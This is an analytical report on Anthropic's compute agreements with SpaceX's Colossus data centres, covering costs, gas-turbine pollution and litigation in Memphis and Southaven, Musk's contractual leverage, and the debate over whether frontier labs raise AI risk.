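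Tom Brown, Anthropic's compute chief, wrote that the company would use the Colossus capacity for inference, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute*. That fits the shortage, which customers experienced as limits and outages. The deal may also affect training, since running Claude in Memphis could free chips elsewhere for building the next model.

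### SpaceX among Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic had already ordered far more capacity than SpaceX could offer, but most of it would come later. Amazon had agreed to supply up to 5 gigawatts, with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of 2026. Google and the chip designer Broadcom had agreed to supply another 5 gigawatts, starting in 2027. Colossus 1 added only about 0.3 gigawatts, but it did so within weeks.

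In September, Anthropic planned to spend $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade. About 80% of that cannot be canceled or must be paid whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which carries a Reuters report on the company's draft prospectus.

| Supplier | Spending in the September 2026 draft | Can Anthropic get out of it? |
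|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Largely not |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion, to July 2033 | No, it must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | No, on similar terms |
| SpaceX | Up to $84.5 billion, through 2029 | Largely, on 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion, to May 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
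| AMD | More than $20 billion | Not reported in September |

The commitments to Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to about $414 billion, or 80% of the total. SpaceX therefore seems to account for about four-fifths of the spending that Anthropic had not firmly committed to. If demand for Claude fell, Anthropic would still owe Google and Amazon for years, but it could drop SpaceX fairly quickly.

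These figures are already out of date. Anthropic's October filing raised the SpaceX ceiling to $120.5 billion and ruled out giving notice before early 2027. Its amended S-1 of 2 November put its total commitments at about $895.4 billion, Cape Fear Advisors reports. Roughly $213.8 billion of that is for arrangements that a party can still terminate or that depend on conditions such as the supplier raising money or finding a site. For example, a $34.9 billion commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its facility. SpaceX had chips already installed, which is valuable to a customer whose other suppliers may still be looking for a building. But SpaceX can also end the contract, so Anthropic could lose the capacity while it still needs it.

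### What the short-term capacity cost

Anthropic told investors that it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. It said this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, but did not say how much more or name the supplier, which was very probably SpaceX.

The extra capacity reduced Anthropic's margins. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose 77% from the second quarter, to $9.9 billion, while revenue rose 47%, to $17.0 billion. That spending was 58% of revenue, up from 48%. Anthropic also had an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to the short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

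Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the expensive chips didn't cause the loss by themselves. They may well have been worth buying, since revenue grew by $5.4 billion over the quarter and compute spending by about $4.3 billion. The difference of about $1.1 billion may not have covered the company's other added costs.

Anthropic intends to replace the higher-priced short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own leased chips come online. Cape Fear Advisors assumes that SpaceX is the first supplier Anthropic would drop.

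### The turbines at Colossus 1

Simon Willison objected to the deal the day after Anthropic announced it. He understood that Anthropic was badly short of compute, but he called signing up with this data centre "a really bad look", because the gas turbines powering it had at first run without Clean Air Act permits or pollution controls. He quoted Andy Masley, a writer known for rebutting exaggerated claims about how much water and land data centres use: "I would simply not run my computing out of this specific data center." Neither opposes data centres in general, so their criticism is hard to dismiss as hostility to the industry.

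Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years. xAI avoided much of the wait by generating electricity with natural gas turbines brought in on trailers. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and fine particles.

The fullest chronology is the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, though the group represents xAI's opponents. It reports that xAI began installing turbines in June 2024 and applied for a permit for 15 of them in January 2025. In April 2025 the group's aerial photographs showed 35 turbines. After the mayor of Memphis said only 15 were running, thermal images showed more than 30 running.

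Officials disagreed about whether this was legal. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that county officials said the turbines needed no permit, although longstanding US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) policy says such machines do. The county health department still denies that the turbines broke the law, according to ProPublica. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it would sue, and xAI removed the unpermitted turbines. The county approved a permit for the other 15 on 2 July. In December the local air pollution board dismissed an appeal as moot, without deciding who was right.

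According to *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), that permit requires selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which removes most of the nitrogen oxides from exhaust. By the time Anthropic arrived, the county had permitted 15 turbines with strict controls, and the unpermitted ones had been gone for most of a year. For Colossus 1, this is a reasonable answer to Willison. Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, says xAI was still adding turbines there until March 2026, which would weaken that answer, but he probably has the years wrong, because one of the articles he cites for the total of 35 turbines dates from April 2025.

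The evidence of harm at Colossus 1 is mixed. At TIME's request, researchers at the University of Tennessee compared satellite readings from before and after June 2024. Average nitrogen dioxide levels had risen by 3%, but peak levels right around the site had risen by 79%. *Air quality tests around xAI's Memphis data center raise questions* (De Chant, 2025) reported that tests for the city in June 2025 found none of ten pollutants at dangerous levels, though the Southern Environmental Law Center complained that the tests had left out an important one. A small average increase with periods of high pollution near the site would fit all these results. Willison also wrote that credible reports linked the site to more hospital admissions, but these air measurements can't confirm that.

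### The turbines at Colossus II

When Willison wrote, Anthropic appeared to be renting only Colossus 1. It now also rents part of Colossus II, where the reply about permits and pollution controls mostly doesn't hold.

Colossus II gets much of its power from turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no permits because they sat on trailers and each would stay less than 12 months. There were 27 turbines by January 2026 and 69 by August, of which only 14 had selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which cuts nitrogen oxide emissions. In March the state permitted a separate, permanent plant of 41 turbines, all with SCR, but construction delays have kept the temporary ones running.

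Qiang and colleagues used two satellites to measure the effect. From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide within 5 kilometres of the turbines was about 50% higher than in the same months of the previous two years. This was the most unusual rise at any of 656 urban locations in the United States since 2020. The rise grew as xAI added turbines, and it extended downwind. About 116,000 people live in the most affected area. Of these, 76% are Black, and two-thirds live across the state line in Tennessee.

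The same researchers estimate that the fleet causes about 4.4 premature deaths a year, or about 8.5 if they use a more recent study of how particles affect mortality. Neither figure includes deaths from ozone or from particles that the turbines emit directly. The turbines without SCR produce about 98% of the nitrogen oxides, and fitting SCR to all of them would prevent about 88% of the estimated deaths.

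The true toll could be higher, because researchers disagree about how much the turbines emit. Qiang and colleagues estimated 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, based on a list of the turbines, how much they ran and how much each model normally emits. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) estimates 870 kilograms an hour from satellite images of the plume, about 19 times what the permanent plant's permit would allow. That figure was multiplied by 1.78 because the method gave readings that were too low at seven power plants with known emissions. Without the correction, it would still be more than double Qiang and colleagues' estimate. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, the higher figure implies about 18 a year. Continuous monitors on the exhaust stacks would settle the question, but Mississippi did not require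 them for the temporary turbines.

Anthropic accounts for only part of this. Under the June terms it had about 105,000 GPUs at Colossus II, between a seventh and a quarter of the total, which was at least 440,000 in mid-June and roughly 770,000 in July. Its share may have changed under the October terms, which did not include a chip count.

### The lawsuit over the Southaven turbines

The NAACP sued xAI over the Southaven turbines in April 2026. On 6 May, the day Anthropic announced its deal, the NAACP asked the court to make xAI shut the turbines down during the case. The Justice Department stepped in on xAI's side in June. Pallone quotes the department as arguing that cutting off Grok's power would threaten national security, because the military uses Grok.

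On 19 October the court refused to let the department end the case, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities’ day in court* (2026), a statement from Earthjustice, another group that represents the NAACP. By 24 October the department had filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department has the power to end the case, Moltzen reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026).

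On 30 October Judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines are not exempt from permits as "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She accepted that the Mississippi regulator had told xAI they were exempt, but held that the regulator's view did not bind the court. The ruling is not a final judgment, but it removes xAI's main defence and weakens the argument that SpaceX did what regulators allowed. xAI's reliance on the regulator could still count in its favour when the court considers penalties.

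The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 69 turbines as one violation, the maximum fine would be about $8.6 million a day. Anthropic alone is due to pay SpaceX about $100 million a day from December 2026, at the price in its October filing. Fines on that scale probably wouldn't persuade SpaceX to switch off the turbines, so an order to install pollution controls would matter more.

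For now, Mississippi allows most of the turbines without SCR to stay until some time between March and July 2027. The ones with SCR must be removed by the end of 2026, so Qiang and colleagues expect the remaining fleet to emit about 16% more per unit of capacity in January than in December. Anthropic cannot leave either of its SpaceX agreements before April.

### What Anthropic can say about the site

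In its 6 May announcement, Anthropic did not mention the turbines, but it did mention a promise to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its US data centres cause. That promise does little for people in Memphis and Southaven, whose main complaint is air pollution. A data centre that generates its own power can keep local bills down by polluting more, a trade-off that Pallone called "unacceptable".

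A better defence is that refusing the deal would not have closed the site. SpaceX told the SEC in June that it could easily find other customers for the capacity, and Google signed up within days. If SpaceX would have sold the capacity anyway, refusing would have spared Anthropic any involvement in the site's pollution but done little to clean the air in Memphis.

This defence doesn't address whether Anthropic could have asked for SCR on the turbines as a condition of enlarging the deal. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the health benefits of SCR on new turbines exceed its cost over 30 years, but not if the turbines stay for only one or two. That gives SpaceX little reason to install it unless a regulator or customer insists. The contracts are not public, so Anthropic may have raised this privately.

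SpaceX has also put off other promises to its neighbours. Pallone writes that xAI committed in 2024 to building an $80 million wastewater recycling plant in Memphis, paused construction in April 2026 and may not resume until March 2027. In July he added that SpaceXAI was "by far" the worst prepared of the companies his staff had met.

### Paying a competitor with a disputed safety record

Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful AI company, pays billions of dollars to one that many safety researchers consider careless. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and xAI later apologised. The day after the posts, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a report on its safety tests. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly called that "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI made a similar complaint. xAI published a safety report the following month. In January 2026 regulators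 in several countries opened investigations after Grok produced sexualised images of real people, and X then restricted the feature.

Marks was criticising xAI's release of Grok 4, ten months before his employer, Anthropic, signed with SpaceX, so he was not judging the contract. His remark is still awkward for Anthropic, which now pays the company he criticised. Musk attached a condition about Claude's conduct to the deal, but Anthropic's announcement set none for SpaceX and did not mention xAI's safety record. It is unclear whether Anthropic has since answered this criticism or the one about the turbines.

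Anthropic could reply that all its large cloud suppliers compete with it. In its draft prospectus, it warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop rival models and that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. That answers the objection that Anthropic is funding a competitor, but not that the competitor is careless.

In May 2026 SpaceX itself described the capacity it was renting out as "unused", which suggests that Grok was not short of chips. This weakens another argument Anthropic could make for buying from SpaceX, that renting the chips keeps them from being used for Grok.

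The argument that someone else would have paid is stronger, as it is for the turbines. It works less well for May 2026, when SpaceX had no other AI customer of Anthropic's size to show investors before its share sale. Some of the money from that sale will probably go towards Grok. How much this matters depends partly on whether Anthropic is right to build frontier AI, because the customers it served with these chips pay for that work.

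Anthropic's need for compute excuses the original deal better than the later one. In May it had customers it could not serve, and few suppliers could deliver within weeks. By October it had had five months to look elsewhere. The NAACP's lawsuit was well under way and Gauld and colleagues had published their measurements, so Anthropic also knew much more about where the electricity came from. It nevertheless enlarged the SpaceX agreements and gave up the right to leave before spring. It was still short of compute, and it told investors that future demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute".

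## Whether Musk can use the contract against Anthropic

Anthropic became more dependent on a competitor when it enlarged its agreements with SpaceX in October 2026. Short-term compute, very probably from SpaceX, already made up about half of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. From early 2027 SpaceX can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, and the published terms don't require it to give a reason. Musk, who would make that decision, has called Claude evil, expects Grok to overtake it, and has claimed a right to take the chips back if Claude harms humanity. Andrew Moore, the former head of Google's cloud AI business, told Roytburg that whoever controls the data centre "really does control the application of artificial intelligence right now".

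SpaceX could seriously damage Anthropic by cutting off its computing power, but it would lose billions of dollars a month until it found new tenants. Anthropic is in more danger of having to pay a higher price than of being cut off.

### The right to "reclaim the compute"

On the day of the announcement in May, Musk wrote that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg noted that the press release did not mention this right and that it was unclear whether the contract included it.

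The passage about Anthropic in SpaceX's May S-1, which Willison reproduced, gives a price, an end date and a notice period but does not mention harm. Neither do the exit terms that Cape Fear Advisors quotes from Anthropic's October filing. But these are summaries, and the contracts could still contain a clause about harm.

If they do, someone has to decide what counts as harm. Willison presumed it would be "Elon himself" and called this "a new form of supply chain risk" for Anthropic. Musk's standard would be hard to predict, because he condemned Claude in February and was satisfied by May, without saying that Anthropic had changed the model. US courts generally expect a company to use such discretion in good faith, but Anthropic's customers wouldn't wait for a lawsuit to finish.

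Musk has made a similar judgement before. In 2022 he refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Sevastopol, in Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. The decision was his, and people still disagree about whether it was right.

Roytburg's claim that this right gives Musk something other compute providers don't have is a bit too strong. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler with about a day's notice because it judged that Parler was failing to remove violent posts. Parler was offline for about five weeks. Musk is unusual because he announced the condition himself on X and runs a competing AI company.

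A harm clause would also matter less once SpaceX can give ordinary notice, because it could then end the agreements without showing that Claude had harmed anyone. Until then, taking back the chips without such a clause would presumably breach the contract. The clause would therefore be most useful if SpaceX wanted to act before 2027, or within days rather than after 90 days' notice.

SpaceXAI has given other customers much less notice than Anthropic negotiated. The night before the Anthropic announcement, it told developers that it would retire Grok 4.1 Fast and several other models on 15 May. Willison quotes one developer who had just spent time and money moving to Grok 4.1 Fast and vowed never to depend on the company's products again.

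### What Musk promised in July

Musk addressed the worry on 9 July, after the X user told him that he could "kill" Anthropic. He replied that, although the companies compete, he "would never cut them off in a way that hurt them badly", and added, "That's not my style." The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk says he was wrong about Anthropic* prints the whole reply.

eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader* (2026) presented this as a refusal to use compute as leverage. Musk promised less than that. He could end the agreements with plenty of warning, or raise the price sharply, and still maintain that he had not cut Anthropic off in a way that hurt it badly.

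His record on this is mixed. SpaceX's launches for Amazon and OneWeb support what he said about his style. But in January 2023, a few months after he bought Twitter (now X), it cut off independent apps such as Tweetbot without warning, then changed its rules to ban them. That April it restricted posts linking to the newsletter company Substack for several days, after Substack announced a feature that competed with Twitter. Those businesses brought Twitter little or no money. Musk has a much stronger reason to keep Anthropic happy because of the rent it pays, not because of his style.

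A contract can bind Musk in a way that a post can't. In 2022 he tried to abandon his agreement to buy Twitter for $44 billion, but Twitter sued, and he completed the purchase at the original price shortly before the trial. Anthropic would find it very hard to enforce the July promise, which is vague and contradicts a written right to leave.

The October amendment protects Anthropic better, but only for a few months. In July, SpaceX was weeks away from being able to give notice, whereas the amendment makes it wait until 2027. Anthropic gave up its own freedom to leave in exchange, so it evidently wanted more than Musk's assurance.

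Gene Munster, the investor who gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years, was also more concerned about Musk than about the wording. "It's less about the actual provision; it's more just about who's running the provision," he told Roytburg. Moore remembers Musk as one of the most vocal people warning that AI threatened human existence, but Musk now predicts a world of abundance.

Munster gave his odds in May, when analysts expected the deal to bring SpaceX $3 billion to $4 billion a year. At the price in Anthropic's October filing, it will bring in about $37 billion a year once SpaceX delivers all the computing power. If Musk changed his mind and ended the deal, he would now give up about ten times as much revenue. But the deal could end within two years even if he doesn't change his mind, because Anthropic intends to replace its short-term compute with cheaper capacity.

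### The hold-up problem

Economists call the danger that Anthropic faces the hold-up problem. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian set it out in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978), and Oliver Williamson developed a similar theory in the same period. A buyer can compare suppliers before signing a contract, but leaving becomes expensive once it has arranged its business around one of them. The supplier can then demand better terms, worth up to roughly what leaving would cost the buyer, without offering more in return.

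Their best-known example was General Motors, which agreed in 1919 to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years. By their account, Fisher exploited the agreement until General Motors bought the whole company in 1926. Ronald Coase later studied the history and found little evidence that Fisher had done so. He argued that a supplier hoping for future orders usually has good reason not to exploit its customer. Both arguments apply to SpaceX, which might be able to exploit its contract with Anthropic but has reason not to if it hopes for more orders.

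In the spring of 2026 Anthropic had not yet committed itself to SpaceX, though few other suppliers could deliver computing power within weeks. It has since raised Claude's usage limits and taken on customers it needs SpaceX's chips to serve. Anthropic could move Claude out of Memphis without much technical difficulty, because the chips there are standard Nvidia models and Claude also runs on Google's and Amazon's, but replacing the capacity would take time. Musk told an investment conference on 6 November that SpaceX can get a data centre running in eight or nine months and that competitors need two and a half years, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). Even at SpaceX's speed, Anthropic would need about three times as long as the notice period to build a replacement.

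Two days later the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said on the *All-In* podcast that if computing capacity became scarce, SpaceX could cancel the contract and sign a new one at two or three times the price, and Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. He expected newly elected Democratic governors to remove tax breaks for data centres and slow construction, which would make existing sites more valuable. In Texas, for instance, governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had campaigned for a pause in approving new data centres.

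Musk replied that the arrangement is a risk for both companies, since SpaceX would earn less if compute became plentiful and cheap, and that neither should complain about the outcome. He didn't rule out SpaceX doing what Palihapitiya described.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that Palihapitiya's price is too high. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in about $1.72 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure. At that rate, the $3.1 billion of compute it will rent from SpaceX each month would support about $5.3 billion of revenue. Anthropic told investors that its short-term compute costs significantly more than the rest, so the real figure is probably lower. If short-term compute costs 50% more for the same amount of computing, the SpaceX compute would support about $4.3 billion of revenue a month.

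The rent would be $6.2 billion a month if doubled and $9.3 billion if tripled. On these estimates, Anthropic would do better to give up the chips than to pay either price for long. It might pay for a few months to avoid losing customers, and the chips that serve customers earn more than the average chip, because the average includes chips used for training. A smaller increase is more plausible. An extra 20% would cost Anthropic about $620 million a month, far less than it would lose by leaving before it had a replacement.

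SpaceX's bargaining power should also shrink as Anthropic's other capacity arrives. Once Anthropic can get equivalent chips from Amazon or Google, it has no reason to pay SpaceX much more than they charge. 凤凰网 points out that if that happens early and new construction elsewhere is slow, Anthropic will be the one able to renegotiate.

### An exit in 2027, step by step

Suppose SpaceX wants to end its agreements with Anthropic as soon as possible, and each agreement allows termination notice from the start of the month in which its non-cancelable period ends.

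| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | SpaceX gives notice on the agreement it can end sooner |
| 1 March | SpaceX gives notice on the other agreement |
| 1 April | Anthropic loses the capacity under the agreement that SpaceX ended in January |
| 30 May | Anthropic loses the rest |

If SpaceX has to wait until the end of January and March, everything would happen about a month later. Either way, Anthropic would have nearly five months between the earlier notice and the loss of its last SpaceX chips, and it would almost certainly take that notice as a warning about the rest. It would still have to replace part of the capacity within 90 days, but the companies haven't disclosed how much.

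Moore expected Anthropic to have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead. By January, Amazon should have delivered most of a gigawatt, and Google's new capacity is due to start arriving during 2027. But Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic expects to pay only about $4.3 billion by the end of September 2027 under its $213.8 billion of conditional or terminable arrangements. Nearly all the capacity under those arrangements would therefore arrive at least four months after SpaceX could have taken back its last chip.

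Some of this computing power may not arrive. On 25 October Musk wrote that lenders had almost entirely stopped financing companies whose revenue depends on AI data centres, and predicted that many small cloud companies would fail. He competes with them to sell compute, so he has an interest in saying this. But Anthropic warned investors that suppliers who lose their financing might deliver late, charge more or not deliver.

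### What each side would lose

After a complete exit, Anthropic would lose the $4.3 billion to $5.3 billion of monthly revenue that the chips support but save $3.1 billion a month in rent, for a net loss of roughly $1.2 billion to $2.2 billion a month. This estimate excludes customers who would not come back once the capacity was restored. Because Anthropic is growing so fast, losing them could be the greater loss.

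Without Anthropic, SpaceX would lose $3.1 billion a month until it found new tenants, and would save little except electricity. In August, SpaceX forecast revenue of about $8.3 billion for December, an annual rate of $100 billion, and Musk repeated the forecast in November. If the forecast is accurate, Anthropic will account for about 37% of SpaceX's revenue that month. SpaceX's new profits depend even more on Anthropic. If "Customer B" is Anthropic, losing its $5.0 billion would have turned SpaceX's third-quarter operating profit of $2.8 billion into a loss of about $2 billion.

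If SpaceX cut Anthropic off without another customer ready, it would lose more money each month than Anthropic would, so a threat to leave the chips idle is hard to believe. A threat to rent them to someone else would be more convincing. Musk's leverage therefore depends heavily on whether SpaceX can "easily" redeploy the chips, as it told the SEC in June.

### Finding other tenants

In late May, Musk said SpaceX was discussing similar deals with others, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal*. On the August earnings call, Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer, said that each compute agreement had better economics for SpaceX than the one before. Musk expected prices to rise. He said the output of memory chips, which he considered the bottleneck, was growing by about 20% a year, while demand was growing by 200% or more.

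Johnsen also announced that SpaceX had signed another $6.7 billion of compute business in the first few weeks of the third quarter. The revenue would come over six months starting in October, at an average of $1.1 billion a month. This appears to be strong evidence that SpaceX can find customers quickly.

But Johnsen didn't name the buyer, and it may have been Anthropic. Six months starting in October would end in March 2027, when one of Anthropic's non-cancelable periods also ends. Anthropic was also expanding its agreements between May and October. The matching dates could be a coincidence, but until SpaceX identifies the buyer, the $6.7 billion is weak evidence that another customer would replace Anthropic.

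Google is a better candidate, since Musk wrote in late November that it wanted more capacity. But it would have to rent a great deal more to replace Anthropic, whose full rent is more than three times Google's $920 million a month. Kowalski (2026) notes in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* that Google can give 90 days' notice from 2027. Both companies could therefore have given up some or all of their SpaceX capacity by early April. Together they pay about $4 billion a month at full price, almost half of SpaceX's forecast December revenue. In a glut, both would have reason to leave or demand lower prices at the same time.

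The hardware further limits the possible customers, because Colossus 1 suits a company with a huge number of users better than one that wants to train a new model. Few companies have enough users to need its full capacity. One of them is OpenAI, which Musk has spent years fighting in court.

SpaceX could probably rent out the capacity again if compute stays scarce, but finding a tenant for this much of it at this price would not be easy. Each month without a tenant would cost SpaceX $3.1 billion. Even if the next tenant paid 20% more than Anthropic, SpaceX would need five months of the higher rent to make up for each month the chips stood idle. SpaceX could limit the idle time by looking for a tenant during the notice period, while Anthropic was still paying.

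### Pressure without termination

SpaceX can benefit from its ability to end the contract by giving notice, even if it never does so. Whenever Anthropic's managers negotiate with SpaceX, they will remember Musk's remark, which Malik reported, that a renewal might cost more. This is ordinary bargaining, and a supplier that had never criticized its customer would do it too.

SpaceX could also give Anthropic worse service, for example by repairing failed hardware slowly. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate, the 325,000 GPUs in Anthropic's June contract would have about 150 interruptions a day. One failure matters less when the chips are serving customers than when thousands of them are training a single model, but slow repairs would gradually leave Anthropic with less capacity than it pays for.

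SpaceX shares the Colossus II site with Anthropic. If power or cooling ran short, or new chips arrived late, SpaceX would have to choose between Grok, Cursor and its tenants. Google negotiated a remedy for late delivery, and Anthropic may have done the same. A contract of this size would also normally include guarantees about uptime and repairs. How well these protect Anthropic depends on how precisely the contract defines them and whether Anthropic can prove that SpaceX repaired its own machines first.

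SpaceX also learns things about Anthropic that a competitor would like to know. Without reading a tenant's data, a landlord can measure how much of it flows in and out and how much electricity the tenant's chips draw. That could reveal when demand peaks, how fast it is growing and perhaps when a new model goes into service. A large order for next year's chips also reveals something about a company's plans. On 23 November, Musk said publicly that Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts, which most suppliers would leave the customer to announce. He may have been guessing, or Anthropic may not have minded.

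### Who can reach Claude on SpaceX's machines

To run Claude for users in Memphis data centers, Anthropic has to load the model's parameters into the memory of computers that SpaceX owns. Anyone who copied the parameters could run the model without Anthropic. Users' questions and documents also pass through these computers.

Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data, which would help it in court if someone at SpaceX copied them. But ownership doesn't determine who can log in to the machines, replace a disk or enter the room, and the S-1 passage about Anthropic doesn't cover such access either.

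Anthropic could reduce the risk of theft by encrypting stored files and keeping the keys itself, letting only its own engineers administer the software, and using a feature of recent Nvidia chips that keeps data encrypted outside the processor while a model is running. These measures would make copying harder but couldn't stop SpaceX from switching the machines off. Stealing a model would be the most reckless way for Musk to use the data centres against Anthropic, because it would expose SpaceX to enormous legal claims and scare off other tenants, including Google.

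### Signs that SpaceX is using its leverage

A termination notice in January would not by itself show that Musk was using the contract against Anthropic. SpaceX might have a better offer or, if Grok 5 turns out well, need the chips for its own customers. Anthropic might be the one to give notice. Musk's jokes are also poor evidence, since there is no sign that he attached a demand to his mockery in November.

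SpaceX's use of the chips afterwards would be better evidence of its motive. If it rents them to another customer at a higher price, it is acting as any supplier would when chips are scarce. If it leaves them idle, or rents them for less than Anthropic is willing to pay, it is giving up money to hurt a competitor. Moving them to Grok would be harder to interpret, because SpaceX could reasonably accept a loss for a year to build a better product.

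A price increase can be compared with what Google pays. If both companies pay more for similar chips in 2027, scarcity is the likely cause. If only Anthropic does, either it bargained badly or SpaceX exploited its dependence. Outsiders would need chip counts to make this comparison, and reports of the October terms didn't include one. Repeated delays or outages that affected Anthropic but not Grok at the same site would also be suspicious.

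The clearest sign that Musk was using the contract against Anthropic would be a demand unrelated to computing. He might, for example, threaten to reclaim the chips unless Anthropic changed Claude's answers on a political subject, delayed a model that competed with Grok, or stopped criticising his companies. If Anthropic gave in quietly, the public would see only a change in its behaviour and could easily attribute it to something else.

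## Whether Anthropic may build what it fears, and whether Musk can say so

Musk's November joke, as IBTimes UK paraphrased it, was that Anthropic might itself create the superintelligence it fears. There is a serious argument in it:

1. Anthropic believes that superintelligence could be catastrophic.
2. Anthropic builds some of the most capable AI models in the world and keeps making them more capable.
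3. So Anthropic may cause the catastrophe it warns about.

Both premises are easy to support. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei published a 38-page essay in January 2026 warning that superhuman AI could do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and sensibly. In July, Musk himself called Anthropic the leader in AI, which supports the second premise.

The conclusion follows, but "may cause" is true of every frontier lab, including Musk's. To show that Anthropic is doing wrong, a critic also has to show that the world is in more danger with Anthropic in the race than without it. Most of the real disagreement is about this claim, which Anthropic denies.

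### Critics outside SpaceX

People with no apparent interest in SpaceX make the same charge as Musk, which makes it harder to dismiss as a competitor's jibe. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the early training of new models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. About 100 million people saw Coxon's posts, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Fortune, 2026).

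In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He also pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the competition and preparing to sell shares.

Mowshowitz (2026) makes the argument in most detail in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He begins with Amodei's claim that careful developers can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it, and thinks Amodei has to assert it because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. That strategy, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top", is to show that responsible practices are possible and get competitors to copy them.

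Amodei says this strategy works best for the company in the lead. So Anthropic races towards superintelligence to lead on safety, and its competitors follow it on both capabilities and safety. Mowshowitz thinks this would be worthwhile only if the safety practices at the "top" were good enough for superintelligence, and he considers them "woefully inadequate". If he is right, Anthropic is speeding up its competitors without making them safe. He adds that Amodei admits the strategy also works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Anthropic could therefore get some of the benefit without pushing the frontier forward.

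Mowshowitz thinks safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, and he supports some of the laws Amodei wants. His argument applies even if Anthropic is entirely sincere, because it depends on his judgement that present methods will fail on much stronger systems. Neither he nor Amodei can yet test that judgement.

### Why Anthropic builds it anyway

Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming whether or not the company takes part, so careful developers should be among the leaders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. He describes Anthropic's course as a "middle way".

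Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how a careful company is supposed to make its competitors safer. It publishes safety techniques that they can adopt. It attracts talented people who care about responsible practices, so competitors have to match those practices to recruit them. It also tells the public about the risks, which helps people oversee the industry. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

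Amodei also gives the standard for judging all this when he says Anthropic set out to make AI less dangerous overall than it would have been without the company. He can't take for granted that Anthropic meets that standard, because its presence may add more danger by speeding up the race than its caution removes.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe without Anthropic would be 10%. If Anthropic's example made the whole industry safer and cut that risk by a fifth, the chance would fall to 8%. But if the extra competition also left everyone less time to prepare and raised the risk by a quarter, the chance would return to 10%, and Anthropic would have made no difference to the risk. If the competition raised the risk by more, the world would be safer without Anthropic. Nobody has measured either effect.

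The two parts of Anthropic's answer are also in tension. If AI will arrive at about the same time whatever Anthropic does, then Anthropic has little effect on how fast other companies work, yet the race to the top requires it to have a large effect on how they behave. Both could be true, since a company might copy a competitor's safety practices without working any faster. But a company that watches Anthropic closely enough to copy its precautions will probably also try to match its models.

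### Speed and caution

Amodei concedes part of the case against him, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly.

Musk's own company is an example of the acceleration. In January he called losing access to Claude a "helpful motivator" for xAI's engineers. SpaceX later bought Cursor largely to catch up in programming, where Claude was ahead. Without Anthropic, Musk would still have had OpenAI and Google to chase, but he might have been in less of a hurry.

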